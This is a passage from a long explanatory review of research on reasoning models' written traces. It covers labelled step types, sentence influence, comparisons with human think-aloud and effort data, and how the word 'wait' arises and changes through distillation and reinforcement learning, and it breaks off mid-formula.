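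The distilled models are more informative when compared with the models they were made from. DeepSeek made its 32-billion-parameter distilled model from a Qwen2.5 model. Exploration makes up 1% of the text from the ordinary Qwen2.5-32B and verification makes up 3%, while each makes up 11% of the distilled model's text. DeepSeek fine-tuned the distilled model on examples, with no reinforcement learning, so copying is enough to give a model this profile. The comparison doesn't show whether a model can acquire the profile without copying.

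Further training can change the profile again. Li and colleagues looked at three methods for making the smallest student write less. One cut its average output from 9,897 tokens to 2,437 and the share of verification from 11% to 7%. Another cut output only to 5,312 tokens and kept verification at 10%. The problems were the same each time, so they alone can't have determined how much verification the model did.

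How similar the models' traces are also depends on how hard the problems are. On the olympiad problems, verification made up about a tenth of the text from each of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B. On 50 school arithmetic problems, it made up 8% of R1's text and 56% of Qwen3's. The divergence between their profiles was 0.003 on the olympiad problems and about 0.16 on the arithmetic problems.

Fifty problems and two models are a small sample, but the difference is very large. Hard problems may leave little room for variation, because a solver has to do a lot of analysis and calculation whatever its habits. Easy problems may need so little work that those habits take up most of the trace. Qwen3's checking looks like one such habit, since it takes up the largest share of the text where there is least to get wrong. Li and colleagues suggest a milder explanation, that checking takes little work when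 the calculation is short. In either case, researchers who compare models only on hard problems will tend to overestimate how similar the models are.

### Working and answer as separate kinds of text

OpenAI and Google hid the traces of o1-mini, o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so Li and colleagues could label only the final answers. These answers look much more like the output of ordinary models than open traces. Exploration made up 1% or less of the answers from each model, and verification made up between 4% and 7%.

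The open reasoning models provide a better comparison, because the same model writes both the trace and the final answer. Short loops between exploring and monitoring were among the patterns that best distinguished the two. The final answers mostly went straight from analysis to calculation to result.

These models therefore have at least two ways of writing about mathematics, the trace and the final answer. In Miller's terms, the two texts perform different actions, because the trace works out a result and the answer presents it to a user. Medawar complained of a similar difference between research and the scientific paper, though here both are texts. The difference doesn't favour copying over need. A model may leave false starts out of its answer because it has finished solving the problem and has nothing left to explore, or because it has learned from textbooks that printed solutions omit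 them.

### Whether a doubt is informative

Models might express doubt in the same way even if their doubt is unrelated to whether a step is correct. Lee and colleagues tested this by having Gemini judge whether each step in the mathematics and science traces was correct, then grouping the steps by the tone of the reflection that followed. Of the steps that a reasoning model went on to approve, 78.1% were correct, compared with 66.2% of those it sounded uncertain about and 45.6% of those it rejected. Gemini saw only the question and earlier steps when it judged correctness, so the tone of the later comment can't have affected its judgments.

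The tone is therefore informative but not very reliable, since nearly half of the rejected steps were right. The size of the effect also depends on which model labels the steps. In DeepSeek-R1's mathematics traces, the gap between approved and rejected steps was 29 percentage points with Gemini's labels and 15 with GPT-5.1's. Even an informative doubt may not affect the rest of the trace, because a model may comment on a mistake in its own text and then continue exactly as it would have anyway.

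Corrections are better evidence that expressions of doubt affect the reasoning. Reasoning models checked individual steps about 19 times per trace and complete answers about six times. When they explicitly corrected a step, Gemini judged 64% of the original steps and 84% of the replacements to be right. The replacements were also more likely to lead to a correct final answer (20% versus 5%). The corrections therefore helped on average, even though most of the steps they replaced were already right.

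On average, 79.6% of the errors that remained in a reasoning model's trace had no chain of links to the final answer, while 6.0% led to a correct answer and 14.4% to a wrong one. Lee and colleagues checked 30 of the unused errors by hand and found that the labeller had missed a link in only 10% of them. In most cases, the model had abandoned the approach or corrected the step.

Reasoning models try things and drop them, but an ordinary model can also leave most of its errors unused. DeepSeek-V3 left 90% of its errors unused on the competition problems, slightly more than DeepSeek-R1, but only 29% on the science questions. The 79.6% is an unweighted average of six rates, one for each reasoning model on each of two tasks, and the rates range from 64% to 89%.

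### Links in the text and influences in the model

An error that is unused in the graph could still have influenced the model, because the model continues to process text it has rejected. Researchers have to intervene to find out which sentences influence the model.

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) measured how much individual sentences matter in several ways, using a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They chose ten mathematics problems that the model got right between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. In their main method, they cut a trace just before a sentence and let the model continue 100 times, then did the same from just after the sentence. They discarded continuations in which the model replaced the sentence with a similar one. They counted the sentence as important if the final answers still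 differed between the two sets.

By this measure, sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt mattered more than calculations or recalled facts. Under forced answering, in which the model must answer at once, calculations moved the answer most. These findings are compatible because a model that has decided on a calculation will usually carry it out, so the decision matters more. A model that must answer immediately has no chance to act on a decision.

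One problem asked how many binary digits there are in the base-16 number 66666. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model was on track to answer 20. This is wrong because the first 6 becomes 0110, and the leading zero doesn't count. The model's expected accuracy fell over several sentences, then rose sharply when it decided to convert the number to decimal, before it had calculated anything. The conversion led it to 19, and it went back to find out why it had thought 20.

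Bogdan and colleagues also measured the influence of one sentence on another by masking. They stopped the model from using a sentence and recorded how much its predictions changed for each later sentence. Lee and colleagues applied the same method to QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B to see if the strongest influences matched the links in their graphs. The masking scores predicted these links better than chance, but no better than guessing that each step depends on the few steps just before it. Lee and colleagues inspected 30 of the strongest influences missing from the graphs and attributed only 23% of these mismatches to labelling mistakes.

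Lee and colleagues conclude that the structure readers see in a trace differs from the structure of influence inside the model. That may be right, but masking is a doubtful measure of influence. Its results correlated at only 0.20 with those of the resampling method in Bogdan and colleagues' traces, and it gives the model an input unlike anything in its training. The mismatch is therefore weak evidence that the links in a trace are misleading, though it is a good reason not to treat a graph of the text as a description of the model's computation.

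Bogdan and colleagues call their work preliminary, and their main results come from one model and 20 traces. The important result for the dispute about form is that sentences of planning and doubt, which look most like convention, affected the answer more than the arithmetic did. The model could easily have got these problems right or wrong. The same sentences may have no effect when the answer is already settled from the start.

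### Similarity inside the models

Models that write similar traces might also process problems similarly internally. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, studied internal similarity in 16 models, but none of them writes long traces. The researchers gave the models 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions, and recorded the activations at the last token of each problem, before the model had written anything. They then scored, from 0 to 1, how closely two models agree on which problems produce similar activations.

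The average similarity between models was 0.875 in the earlier layers and 0.274 in the later layers, which start where a probe could first predict whether the model would answer correctly. Usama and Chang conclude that models take in problems in similar ways but differ in how they produce an answer.

The high figure is less impressive when compared with a baseline. Untrained models had a similarity of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained models in the same test. Much of the similarity therefore comes from the models' shared design, and training reduces it. Comparisons of traces also need a baseline, because any two accounts of the same problem will have something in common. The 0.010 between QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 is informative mainly because the ordinary models were at 0.083.

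On science questions and popular misconceptions, models were more alike on the problems that most of them got wrong, but on mathematics they were more alike on the ones that most got right (a similarity of 0.89, against 0.76 for the hard ones). Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed have to use similar ones. They proposed this after seeing the results, but it is what the task explanation would predict for mathematics. It may not hold for other subjects.

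These findings show that similarity at one stage of processing need not extend to the next, so similar traces do not establish that QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 solve problems by the same internal steps. The findings do not show what happens inside a reasoning model while it writes.

### What labelled traces can miss

The researchers chose the categories before they compared the models. All eight labels describe things that problem-solvers do, so the researchers will find those things in any account of solving a problem. They can show that one model checks more than another, but they can't detect a kind of step that has no label. Some labels also depend on wording. A sentence with "maybe" tends to count as exploring, whether or not the model was considering an alternative.

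People seem to agree much more easily on whether a sentence is a check than on what kind of thinking a whole trace contains. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026), annotators judged whether traces used formal logic or everyday reasoning. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.29 for a reasoning model and 0.15 for an ordinary one. With a different scheme, agreement for the reasoning model rose to 0.48.

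Language models did nearly all the labelling in these studies, and they may have learned the same conventions as the models whose traces they labelled. A labeller trained on thousands of traces might label "let me verify" as verification whether or not the model checks anything. Tests against human labels reduce this worry but don't remove it, because people also have only the words to judge from.

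The range of models is narrow too. Lee and colleagues covered three reasoning models, all open, and the open traces in Li and colleagues' study come from seven models, three of them distilled from DeepSeek-R1. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (Luo, Ren and colleagues, 2026) looked at working from four closed models, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5. It found a similar mix of activities but large differences in length and branching, and Astra rarely wrote "Wait". This working may not match the models' hidden traces. If it does, a model can go through the genre's usual activities while rarely using its best-known word.

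## Do traces resemble the way people solve problems?

If problems require any solver to follow the usual form, people should follow it too. People rarely write down everything they think, so psychologists ask them to think aloud, saying whatever comes to mind while they work. The researchers record the session, divide the transcript into steps and label each step, much as Lee and colleagues labelled reasoning traces.

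### When speech is good evidence of thought

K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon set out the conditions for trusting think-aloud transcripts in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980). They argued that people can report only what they are attending to, which is roughly the content of short-term memory. Someone doing a sum in their head can say the numbers as they come up. Someone rotating a shape in their mind must first put an image into words, which slows them down but shouldn't change the steps they take. If the researcher asks for reasons, however, the person has to think about things they would otherwise ignore, and may solve the problem differently. Researchers should therefore ask people to keep talking rather than explain themselves, and should collect the report during the task or immediately afterwards. Even a good transcript will miss well-practised steps, because people do them without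 attention.

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers picked the one on the far right much more often than the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and almost everyone denied that it had affected their choice when asked directly. In other studies, people who had only heard a description of the situation gave much the same explanations as the people who had been in it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often work out a plausible cause for their behaviour instead of observing the real one.

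These findings are compatible, since Nisbett and Wilson mostly asked people afterward what had caused their behavior. A reasoning trace meets one of Ericsson and Simon's conditions, because the model writes it before the answer. But their theory depends on how human short-term memory works, so it gives no reason to expect a trace's words to match what is in the model's activations.

Li, Fan and colleagues labelled traces using episodes that Alan Schoenfeld had developed from recordings of students and mathematicians. In *Learning to Think Mathematically* (1992), Schoenfeld reported that in about 60% of their attempts, students read the problem, quickly chose an approach and stuck to it whatever happened. By contrast, a mathematician working on a difficult geometry problem spent more than half his time making sense of it, dropped several unpromising ideas and often commented on his own progress.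 He solved it, although he had fewer of the relevant facts to hand than most of the students. After Schoenfeld taught a course in which he kept asking students what they were doing and why, fewer than 20% of their attempts followed the old pattern.

Hard problems therefore don't force everyone to doubt and check their work. Many students did neither, and they could learn to do both from a teacher. This counts against the simplest version of the task explanation and fits the example of long division, which people learn by copying and which is also useful.

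Thinking aloud for a researcher is also a conventional way of talking. Participants know that somebody will listen, and the instruction to keep talking encourages phrases that fill a silence. When Schoenfeld asked students to estimate the number of cells in a human body, those working alone calculated the body's volume in needless detail. He thought they felt they had to produce some mathematics for a mathematics professor, and he came to prefer recording students in pairs. Some of the resemblance between AI traces and think-aloud transcripts could therefore come from similar conventions of genre.

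### The same thirty problems for people and models

The largest direct comparison is *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta and colleagues, 2025). It lists 28 elements of reasoning from cognitive science, in four groups. The first is properties that valid reasoning must have, such as logical coherence. The second is ways of controlling one's own thinking, such as managing goals or assessing what one knows. The third is ways of organising knowledge, such as by cause or by order in time. The fourth is operations such as checking, backtracking and working forward from known facts.

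The team wrote 30 problems that need no expert knowledge: ten story problems with a definite answer, ten that ask for a diagnosis and a remedy, and ten open-ended cases. Online participants solved some of them while thinking aloud, which produced 1,346 transcripts. Fifteen open models each produced one trace per problem, for a total of 450. GPT-4.1 scored every transcript and trace for each element, with 0 for absent, 1 for partly present and 2 for clearly present, and the team adjusted the scores for length.

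One problem describes a close friend who takes a day or two to answer texts but is attentive in person. A participant took 285 words to diagnose a mismatch in communication styles and included their own feelings: "I think the reason it hurts is because timely texting is important to me." A small Olmo 3 model took 744 words to reach the same diagnosis. It stated its goal, broke the situation down and wrote about "the user" in the third person.

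Every element people used also appeared in the models' traces, and 25 of the 28 scored higher in the traces. This may be partly because models write more. The length adjustment divides scores by the logarithm of the length, so a 744-word trace loses less than a fifth of its score relative to a 285-word transcript. People may also have done things they didn't mention, as Ericsson and Simon would expect.

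Here are the average scores for five elements, separated by whether the final answer was right:

| Element | People, right | People, wrong | Models, right | Models, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical coherence | 1.81 | 1.02 | 1.94 | 1.76 |
| Attention to relevant details | 1.29 | 0.78 | 1.64 | 1.05 |
| Judging overall progress | 0.69 | 0.56 | 1.06 | 0.46 |
| Checking a step or result | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
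| Backtracking | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.13 |

The elements that best predicted a right answer were largely the same for people and models. They included working forward from known facts, attending to relevant details and breaking a problem into parts. Li, Kargupta and colleagues suggest that any reasoner may need these elements to solve the problems. This overlap is the best support for the task explanation in their study, although the elements are so general that it is hard to imagine a good solution without them.

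When people got a problem wrong, their transcripts were much less coherent than when they got it right. The models' traces were almost as coherent when they failed, so a reader who relies on coherence could easily miss the failure. The models' checking fell even more sharply than people's did, so reduced checking is a better warning sign than reduced coherence in this sample. Reduced checking may not cause failure, because models also check less on open-ended problems. On problems with no definite answer, GPT-4.1 graded responses against one written by Claude, so "wrong" may sometimes mean only that a person answered differently from a model.

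Self-awareness, meaning comments on one's own knowledge or ability, was one of the few elements on which people scored higher than the models overall. Their lead came from failed attempts, in which some remarked that they weren't good at this type of problem. Among right answers alone, the models scored slightly higher (0.87 against 0.82). The averages imply that people were right in about 38% of their attempts and the models in about 79%, so failed attempts count for more in people's overall score.

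People and models differed more clearly on open-ended problems than on story problems. When the problems were open-ended, people commented more on their goals and their own limits, while models did less of both. People checked at about the same rate on both kinds of problem, but models checked much less on the open-ended ones. Li, Kargupta and colleagues connect this to training on problems with verifiable answers. If models checked according to need, there would be no obvious reason for them to check less on problems that leave more room for doubt. Reward, or a habit learned from mathematics, explains the drop better.

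Models and people also ordered the elements differently. In the team's wider collection of traces, models most often started working forward at once, doing so in 45% of traces on diagnosis problems. In successful traces on those problems, models tended to pick out the relevant details first, as people usually did. The team then turned the patterns of successful traces into written advice and placed it before new problems. The five strongest models gained 9.7 percentage points on open-ended problems, while the weakest five lost accuracy on average. The order therefore seems to matter for models able to follow it, although a language model graded these answers too.

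Comparisons between models and people depend heavily on the sample and the labels. The Decoder's *New study maps how AI models think* describes what appears to be an earlier version of the study, in which people used more abstraction than models. In the revised version, models score higher on abstraction, at 0.79 against 0.49 for people.

### Effort and difficulty

Models write more on the problems that take people longer. Copied wording could explain why a trace sounds like a person, but it is less obvious how it could explain this pattern. In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025) compared the number of tokens in a model's trace with human response times on seven kinds of task. MIT News reports that, for both people and models, arithmetic took the least effort and puzzles from the ARC challenge, in which the solver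 must work out how one coloured grid turns into another, took the most.

In *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, Hu and Wang (2026) report that DeepSeek-R1's correlation averaged 0.57 within a task and was 0.97 across tasks, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. The 0.97 is less informative because it rests on only seven points, and almost any solver will spend longer on grid puzzles than on short sums. The within-task correlation is a harder test because it compares problems of the same kind.

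Part of that match might come from the length of the questions, since a long question takes a person longer to read and gives a model more to restate. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, controlled for question length statistically. In the study, 120 people solved short puzzles by choosing the likelier explanation of a story. In one, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and later "they had to make it seem like part of the act." The choices are that Alec jumped up in front of everyone or that his phone rang during a performance, and the correct answer is the phone. Arthur chose this kind of problem because its form gives no clue to how hard it is, so a model can't write more simply because a problem looks difficult.

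The correlations that remained ranged from 0.23 to 0.55 for seven reasoning models. DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model asked to think step by step, reached 0.20. R1's 0.33 was not reliably higher, so a model can show at least some of the match without being trained to write long traces. A single trace is a noisy measure of effort. When Arthur averaged 25 traces per puzzle from the smaller GPT-oss model, using a setting that varies its output, the model's correlation rose from 0.41 to 0.55.

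People and models also failed on similar puzzles. People were right on 82.5% of the puzzles R1 got right, but only 47.8% of those it got wrong. Arthur takes this as a sign that the models were reasoning about the puzzles, not remembering them. But each puzzle had only two options, so people did no better than chance on the ones R1 missed. Some of those may not have a clearly better answer.

### Is the effort needed?

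A correlation between trace length and human effort doesn't show that the model needed the longer traces. In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) varied the length of the larger GPT-oss model's traces on six of the tasks, and in one condition removed the trace. Accuracy barely changed on five of the six. On those five, the model seems to have written longer traces for the problems that people found harder, even though it could have answered nearly as well with no trace.

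Vankov and colleagues propose that models learned this pattern from training data that pair harder problems with longer demonstrations. On that view, length is another convention of the genre. They also report that the model wrote about as much for single-digit sums as for double-digit sums, while people took longer over the double-digit ones.

That comparison used only 12 sums, and a larger one suggests the opposite. Hu and Wang looked at 168 arithmetic problems and four sources of difficulty, such as carrying a digit or adding a third number. Traces were longer on average for the harder kind of problem in 47 of 48 comparisons. These comparisons overlap a good deal because they repeat the same problems at three reasoning-effort settings, which hardly changed trace length on arithmetic. More interestingly, carrying reliably slowed people when the sum was in digits but not when it was in words,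 and the larger GPT-oss model's traces had the same pattern. A general habit of writing more for difficult-looking problems wouldn't obviously produce that pattern.

Marin Dujmović also objected, in Hu and Wang's summary, that two systems can behave in correlated ways without sharing a mechanism, just as a cyclist and a lorry both slow down on steep hills. De Varda and colleagues replied that they were claiming a match in how much effort problems receive, not in the procedure for solving them. This defence is reasonable, but it leaves open whether the traces are faithful.

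### Can a model copy the effort?

Distilled models offer a test of the copying explanation. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, compared R1, the six models that DeepSeek distilled from it, and the ordinary versions of those six. They used six of de Varda and colleagues' tasks, leaving out the grid puzzles:

| Model | Average correlation with human response times |
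|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model | 0.56 |
| Six ordinary Qwen and Llama models | 0.53 |
| Six models distilled from R1 | 0.34 |

The distilled models wrote about as much as R1 overall but divided that length differently among the problems, and they matched people less well than the ordinary models did. Training on R1's traces therefore did not fully teach them how much to write for each problem. If length were only a convention that models pick up from demonstrations, as Vankov and colleagues suggest, these models should have learned it well.

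Hu and colleagues conclude that the human-like pattern emerges from reinforcement learning. Their figures make this doubtful, because ordinary models already showed most of the pattern without being trained as reasoning models. Those models could have learned it from human text, since people write more about harder problems, or it could arise because harder problems may need more steps. Reinforcement learning may have preserved or strengthened the pattern in R1, but a gap between 0.56 and 0.64 is weak evidence of a new ability.

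Their account of the distilled models also has a problem. They say that distillation multiplies the length of the ordinary model's output by about 2.44 on every problem. But they correlated log length with log time, and multiplying every length by 2.44 adds the same constant to every log length, which leaves the correlation unchanged. Since the correlation fell from 0.53 to 0.34, distillation must also have changed which problems got the longer traces.

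### Attempts that fail

People and models can agree on which problems are hard but still respond to difficulty differently. Han-yu Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, separated agreement about difficulty from the response to it by comparing successful and failed attempts at the same problem. Wang reanalysed de Varda and colleagues' data on three tasks and the underlying human records.

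On the grid puzzles, models wrote more on the puzzles that took people longer, although the correlations were low (0.16 to 0.30 for five reasoning models). Within a single puzzle, people's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones, while the models' failed traces were about 26% longer than their successful ones. These percentages assume that Wang used natural logarithms. On a test of everyday intuition, the estimated differences were in the same directions, though the human difference was small and uncertain. On a test of relations between items, successful attempts were longer for both people and models when Wang analysed the two groups separately. Each model made only five to eight errors on that test, so this result is weak evidence.

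The title suggests that people give up, and some did. The quickest quarter of failed human attempts at the grid puzzles had a median of 16 edits. But the slowest quarter had a median of 79, so other people worked hard and still failed. Wang explains the difference by the expected value of continuing. A solver should continue while the likely improvement in the answer outweighs the downside of another step. For a person, the downside is time and boredom, but a model trained mainly on whether its answer is right may have little reason to stop early.

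The data can't show how any one solver decides when to stop. They contain one trace per model for each problem, so Wang compares different models that succeeded or failed on the same problem, and the human records don't identify who made each attempt. Weaker attempts may take longer to reach an answer the model will accept, which would also make failures long.

At similar lengths, failed traces on the grid puzzles contained about 0.4 more hedging words, such as "wait" and "hmm", per thousand characters than successful ones. On the relations test, failed traces instead repeated more of their own phrases. The hedging therefore had some connection with real difficulty, but it could come either from a model that is failing or from one that has learned how failing sounds.

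## Where did models get words such as “wait”?

In January 2025 DeepSeek reported that its model R1-Zero had learned to reconsider its work without being shown how. *DeepSeek-R1* includes part of a trace that an intermediate version of the model wrote while solving the equation √(a − √(a + x)) = x. After a few lines of algebra, the model writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and returns to the first step. Because R1-Zero was a zero-RL model, with no example traces to imitate, DeepSeek concluded that the right incentives are enough for a model to develop such strategies. Other researchers adopted "aha moment" as the name for this change, though some doubted that it had happened.

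DeepSeek also counted how often ten reflective words appeared, including "wait", "mistake", "however" and "check". The list merged suggestions from three people. The words' combined count rose five- to sevenfold over training. "Wait" was nearly absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. But at step 8,200 DeepSeek doubled the maximum output length to 65,536 tokens, and the traces suddenly got longer. Because the counts are totals rather than rates, longer traces would raise them even if the model used the words at the same rate.

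A model can go back over a faulty step or write "wait" without doing the other, so the ability and the word may have different origins.

### Base models could already reconsider

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether reinforcement learning created the aha moment by looking for reflection in DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model that DeepSeek had turned into R1-Zero. They gave it 500 mathematics problems, searched its answers for keywords, and checked the results against a language model's judgments. V3-Base reflected fairly often. In an answer about Pascal's triangle it wrote "\*awkward silence\* Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again", which sounds more like an internet forum than a textbook. R1-Zero reflected more often on the same problems, but more reflection did not necessarily mean higher accuracy.

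In an earlier blog post, Liu, Chen and colleagues found similar passages in every family of base models they tried except Llama 3. They left "wait" off their list of words that signal reflection, because a base model may write it without reflecting. The most common phrases also differed between models, which the researchers tentatively attribute to the models' pretraining data.

*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), by Essential AI, dates the ability earlier still. The researchers took 40 snapshots of OLMo 2 models at different points in pretraining. They gave each snapshot six sets of problems, together with working that led to a wrong answer, then added "Wait," and let the model continue. Some of the working came from other models and contained deliberate errors, and some came from the OLMo models' own failed attempts. Across the 240 combinations of snapshot and problem set, the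 models reflected at least once in 231 when the errors came from elsewhere, and in 154 when the errors were their own. Snapshots with more pretraining recovered more often.

"At least once" is an easy standard to meet on sets of dozens to thousands of problems. The researchers also supplied the "Wait," themselves, so the experiment shows that a half-trained model can respond to the word but doesn't show that it would write the word on its own. Kou and colleagues later found that the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 base model wrote "wait" only 0.16 times per 1,000 tokens, and that three models the Allen Institute had trained from that base model never wrote it.

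Reinforcement learning can also bring out self-correction without words such as "wait". *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) describes a replication of R1's training in which the model learned complex self-correction but never adopted the "Wait, wait" style.

These results are consistent with Subbarao Kambhampati's explanation in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*. Reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the model already produces occasionally, so the starting model must guess fairly well. If the right answer is among the model's 15 most likely guesses, training can make it the most likely. Similarly, reinforcement learning could make reconsidering much more common without having introduced it.

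### Following the word through training

In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou and colleagues traced the word "wait" by comparing how often 120 models used it, in any spelling, in their solutions to competition mathematics problems. They treated the word as absent if it occurred less than once per 20,000 tokens.

Their main evidence comes from 18 zero-RL runs that started from base models without the word. Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but "wait" stayed below the threshold in 17 of the runs. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B wrote it four times in almost 2.4 million tokens. "Hmm" and "hold on" didn't replace it either. In the researchers' own runs on Qwen2.5-Math models, nearly every sentence-opening word of this type was "however".

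The accuracy gains are somewhat inflated, since a base model can score badly just because it handles the prompt badly. Open-Reasoner-Zero's base model scored 10.8% with one prompt and 35.8% with another. Kou and colleagues also changed a rule after seeing some early results, deciding to exclude released models that fell far short of their published accuracy when retested. That matters little here, since the result without the exclusion is 22 runs out of 23.

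The clearest comparison is between models that companies and researchers made from the same base, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B:

| Model | Training after the base | Accuracy | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | None | 36% | Under 0.01 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Zero-RL | 91% | Under 0.01 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | Zero-RL | 76% | Under 0.01 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Fine-tuning on R1's traces | 90% | 3.25 |
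| QwQ-32B | Fine-tuning on unpublished examples, then reinforcement learning | 90% | 4.42 |

Open-Reasoner-Zero solved about as many problems without "wait" as QwQ did with it, though the researchers cut solutions off at 8,192 tokens, which may have lowered the scores of the wordier models. The DAPO paper gives an example in which "wait a moment" seemed to emerge during training. The phrase occurred less than once per 100,000 tokens, so the example was probably an isolated case. This is a good reason to ask how often a behavior occurs when someone presents a striking trace.

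By contrast, of 14 models that were fine-tuned on traces and whose base lacked "wait", 13 began using the word. The exception, Nvidia's OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, wrote it only 0.2 times per 1,000 tokens and tended to open sentences with "but" and "perhaps" instead. It was trained on traces from a later version of R1, so it may have picked up that version's phrasing.

In one model, OLMo 3, "wait" became common during mid-training, when the Allen Institute added reasoning traces to the data. The 7-billion-parameter version wrote the word 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens after pretraining, 4.03 times after mid-training, and 4.94 times as a finished base model. The timing suggests that the model learned the word from the traces, but mid-training also included a lot of other mathematics, and accuracy rose from 0.1% to 35.7% over the same stage. Kou and colleagues can tie the word to a stage of training,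 but not to particular documents. A panel read 27 examples of "wait" from the mid-trained model and judged only 15 of them to be reflective.

One zero-RL run did introduce the word. Qwen3-4B-Base wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens, but General-Reasoner, a model trained from it, used the word 0.29 times per 1,000 tokens, mostly in corrections such as "Wait, there's a discrepancy here." A model trained the same way from the larger Qwen3-14B-Base used it 0.04 times per 1,000, just below the threshold. Kou and colleagues suspect that the word was already latent in the smaller base model, since Alibaba used a lot of synthetic and reasoning data in pretraining, though it isn't clear whether that data included traces. Their own zero-RL run on Qwen3-4B-Base offers some support, as use of the word rose briefly to 0.08 per 1,000 tokens and then fell back to 0.03.

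None of the 18 runs used a model near the size of R1-Zero, so they don't settle what happened in its training. Liu and colleagues' examples show that V3-Base could write "wait", and DeepSeek's counts show that the word was rare at first. The most likely explanation is that the base model occasionally wrote the word and reinforcement learning made it more frequent. Confirming this would require knowing how often V3-Base wrote it before reinforcement learning began, which a few examples can't show.

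### What reinforcement learning does to a word the model already has

When the Allen Institute applied zero-RL to OLMo 3, the frequency of "wait" rose from 4.9 to a peak of 17.0 occurrences per 1,000 tokens, then fell to 12.4 in the released model. Like OLMo 3, Xiaomi's MiMo had reasoning data in its pretraining mix, and its rate rose from 4.95 to 6.62 under zero-RL.

OLMo 3's use of "wait" increased most on easy problems. On one set of difficult competition problems the rate went from 5.0 to 7.4, but on school arithmetic it went from 4.6 to 17.1. If the word marked real difficulty, the opposite should happen. Qwen3 similarly fills its solutions to easy sums with checks. But OLMo 3 Think, which the Allen Institute fine-tuned on traces before reinforcement learning, used "wait" more on the competition problems than on the arithmetic.

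The effect varied with the training recipe. Kou and colleagues ran their own reinforcement learning from the same OLMo 3 base for 400 steps, without the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. The rate fell to 0.81 times its original level, while in the Allen Institute's run it rose to 1.58 times by the same step. With a small penalty, the result was inconclusive.

They also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which didn't use the word, on 512 correct solutions whose sentences opened with "Wait,". The model then wrote it 7.5 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, it didn't write "wait" once in three million tokens, although they had predicted that the training would make the word more frequent. Its accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%. About half of the fine-tuned model's outputs had run into the length limit and received no reward, so the training could have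 been penalizing length rather than the word. But the word also disappeared when the researchers raised the limit and counted only finished outputs.

A second model, fine-tuned on the same solutions with "Next," in place of "Wait,", also lost most of its openers, keeping about 12%. The planted words probably contributed little, since the solutions worked equally well with either. OLMo 3 had learned "wait" from real traces, where it often came with an actual check, and that may be why the word survived. The experiment didn't test this directly, and the training recipes also differed.

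### Grammaticalization

Kou and colleagues describe these changes using a concept from historical linguistics called grammaticalization, the process by which an ordinary word or phrase takes on a grammatical function. "Going to" once described only movement, as in "I am going to the market", but it now also marks the future, as in "it is going to rain". As the new use spreads, the expression tends to settle into a fixed position, lose some of its meaning and get shorter, as "going to" did when it became "gonna".

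The form of OLMo 3's "wait" did wear down under zero-RL:

| | Base model | After zero-RL |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrences written "Wait," with a capital and a comma | 88.9% | 37.5% |
| Repetitions such as "Wait, wait", per 1,000 occurrences | 118 | 213 |
| Average length of a sentence that opens with the word | 11.8 words | 6.1 words |
| Occurrences that open a sentence | 89.6% | 89.4% |

On one problem that both the base model and the final version solved, the base model wrote "wait" 10 times and the final version wrote it 36 times, though its trace was only about a quarter longer. The base model used the word to question results ("Wait, is that correct?"), while the final version also used it to restate things that were already right ("Wait, 2 is 2/1.").

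The rest of the analogy did much worse. The word's position was fixed before reinforcement learning started. In OLMo 3 Think, the comma became more common during reinforcement learning, not less. Of the six predictions the researchers registered in advance, three failed, one had an inconclusive test, and two were not tested. They now claim only that a marker needs an earlier source and that its form can wear down. Human languages change as speakers pass them on to learners, while OLMo 3 changed in response to a reward, so it isn't surprising that the two don't change in the same way.

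### Does "wait" still signal a mistake?

The most interesting failed prediction was that the model would write "wait" about as often after a correct step as after a wrong one, as it should if the word had become an empty habit. To test this, Kou and colleagues took the opening steps of a correct solution, made a copy with one arithmetic error, and had the model continue both. They recorded whether "wait" appeared within two sentences, counting it as a hit after the error and a false alarm after the correct version.

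Either rate is misleading on its own, because a model that wrote "wait" after everything would have a perfect hit rate. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people notice faint signals, combines the two into a measure of sensitivity:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

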